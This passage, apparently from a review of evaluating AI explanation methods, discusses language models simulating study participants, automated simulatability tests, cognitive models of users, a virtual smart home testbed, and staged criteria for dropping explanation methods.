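| Recourse | Rate their willingness to make changes after a loan refusal | Not ranked | 0.51 |

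The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because three conditions have only six possible orders and a random order correlates positively with the human one half the time. A correlation of 0.5 can mean that the model put the wrong explanation first. Exact matches are a stricter measure. In the three studies with three conditions, models reproduced the human order 18 times out of 42, compared with seven expected by chance. Language models seem to capture something about how people respond, but they are too similar to one another for the 42 results to count as independent tests.

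Only GPT-5 mini matched the human order in all three, and newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus had lower average correlations across the five studies. Tests on new studies are needed to find out whether GPT-5 mini is a better stand-in or its result was partly luck. The recourse result shows only that the models, like people, were less willing to make bigger changes. It does not compare explanation methods.

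Some of the adaptations also changed the task. The teaching study had used a formula for blood alcohol that the models probably knew, so the researchers replaced it with meaningless variables. They also tried a second reliance task, classifying biographies, but the models did so well unaided that explanations could help only a little. The researchers left this task out of the main results.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that language models can do well in these tests while barely using the explanations. The models had to predict a text classifier's output. The classifier mislabeled half of the test texts, so a model that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, a language model scored over 70% after seeing only the category names, with no examples or explanations. It apparently made many of the same mistakes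 as the classifier.

Adding explanations changed few of the language model's answers. When the classifier sorted biographies by profession, one explanation method linked "dentist" to words such as "teeth", while another gave only academic words that counted against that profession. The language model scored 71% with both methods.

*ConSim* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, tried to prevent this by replacing category names with labels such as "Class 1". Poché and colleagues tested that solution with a dummy explanation that revealed which name each label stood for. It beat every real explanation method, although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked. They recommend including a dummy like this in every such test and using tasks that a language model can't solve from what it already knows. Their models were small, with at most 15 billion parameters. Larger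 ones might make better use of explanations, but they might also know more answers in advance.

Other researchers ask language models for opinions. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user and rate explanations on qualities such as clarity and faithfulness. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.693. Such ratings may help improve an explanation's wording, but people in the pension study were equally satisfied with useful and empty explanations, so even a perfect imitation of their ratings would not distinguish the two.

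A more general reason for caution is that language models' answers can diverge from people's when a small change in wording greatly alters a question's meaning. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found this in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, even with a model trained specifically on data from psychology experiments.

### Building in human limits

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, argues that better simulations will need to model how people think. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) do this in *CoAX* for people predicting an AI's output from feature attributions. They first asked 20 students to think aloud while doing the task. Some compared the case with earlier ones they remembered, some added up the contributions in their heads, and some looked at which inputs were important but ignored their values.

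The researchers turned each strategy into a program with a limited memory. The program predicts the answer from similar past cases, giving each one a weight of

*e*^(−*αd*) × *t*^(−*λ*),

where *d* is how different the past case is, *t* is how long ago the person saw it, and *α* and *λ* control how quickly the weight falls. If *λ* is 0.5, for example, a case from four minutes ago counts half as much as an equally similar one from a minute ago. The program ignores cases that have faded too far.

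These programs matched people's decisions better than ordinary machine-learning models did. Unlike an accuracy score, they can also suggest why an explanation fails. For instance, if people ignore the inputs' values, a designer could display the values and their contributions together. But the programs simulate lay people doing a prediction task with five inputs, so they would need much more work before they could represent a fraud analyst or a doctor.

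### Real people in a simulated home

Researchers can also save money by keeping real participants and simulating their surroundings. *V-SHiNE* (Sadeghi, Scholz and colleagues, 2026) describes a virtual smart home that people explore in a web browser. Researchers can set up the rooms, devices and automation rules without wiring a real house, and can choose whether explanations appear automatically, on request or in a chat.

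For example, a participant tries to turn off a heater, but it stays on. The explanation is that the room is below 15°C. If she asks why, she learns that a window is open and it is cold outside. The system records her rating of the explanation and what she does next, so researchers can check whether she closes the window.

The developers used V-SHiNE in a study of 159 people that compared fixed explanations with ones that adapted to the situation. They cite the study as evidence that the system is practical, and leave the comparison to a separate paper. Because the participants are real people, a study like this can reveal misunderstandings that testing with a trained algorithm would miss. But participants in a virtual home don't feel cold or pay the heating bill, so they may be more patient or more careless than they would be at home.

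### When to drop a method

*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) combines these approaches into a four-stage workflow by adding simulation to Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels of evaluation. Researchers start with computed scores, run simulations, conduct a simplified user study, and finally test the remaining methods with real users on the real task.

Neither of the two projects followed this order. The fraud review project tested with real users first and ran a simulation later. In the other project, participants did a simplified version of matching research papers to reviewers. Highlights from popular explanation methods made them more confident but less accurate. Highlights designed for the task, which marked similar passages in the documents, improved their accuracy. The researchers planned to test these in a more realistic setting. The simplified study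 was therefore worth running, although it can't show how real conference organisers would perform.

Chen and Talwalkar do not say what should count as failing a stage, but the experiments with analysts, doctors and online workers suggest the following rules.

| Stage | Good reason to drop a method | Poor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Its explanations barely change when the model's weights are replaced with random numbers, or they do no better than random rankings on several deletion tests | It scores slightly lower than a rival |
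| Simulation | Several kinds of algorithm gain too little from it to matter, though they do well with a test explanation known to contain the answer | One algorithm shows no significant gain |
| Simplified user study | People decide no better with it than with a placebo, and the results rule out a worthwhile gain | People dislike it or can't use it to predict the model |
| Real users | The results rule out a gain large enough to justify the extra time, or show that it makes decisions worse | The gain is not statistically significant |

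The rule for simulation needs an exception when the intended users have relevant knowledge that the algorithm lacks, or when the explanation would mainly save them searching. In those cases, researchers should use the simulation only to decide which methods to test first.

How much a simulation saves depends on how many helpful methods it rejects. Suppose four of 20 methods would help users. If a simulation passes 90% of the helpful methods and 30% of the others, about eight go on to user studies, and nearly half of those are helpful. If it passes only half of the helpful methods and still 30% of the others, about seven go on, but two of the four helpful methods are lost. Existing comparisons between simulated and real users cover too few methods to estimate these rates. Researchers could start to measure them by occasionally running a user study on a method that failed the simulation.
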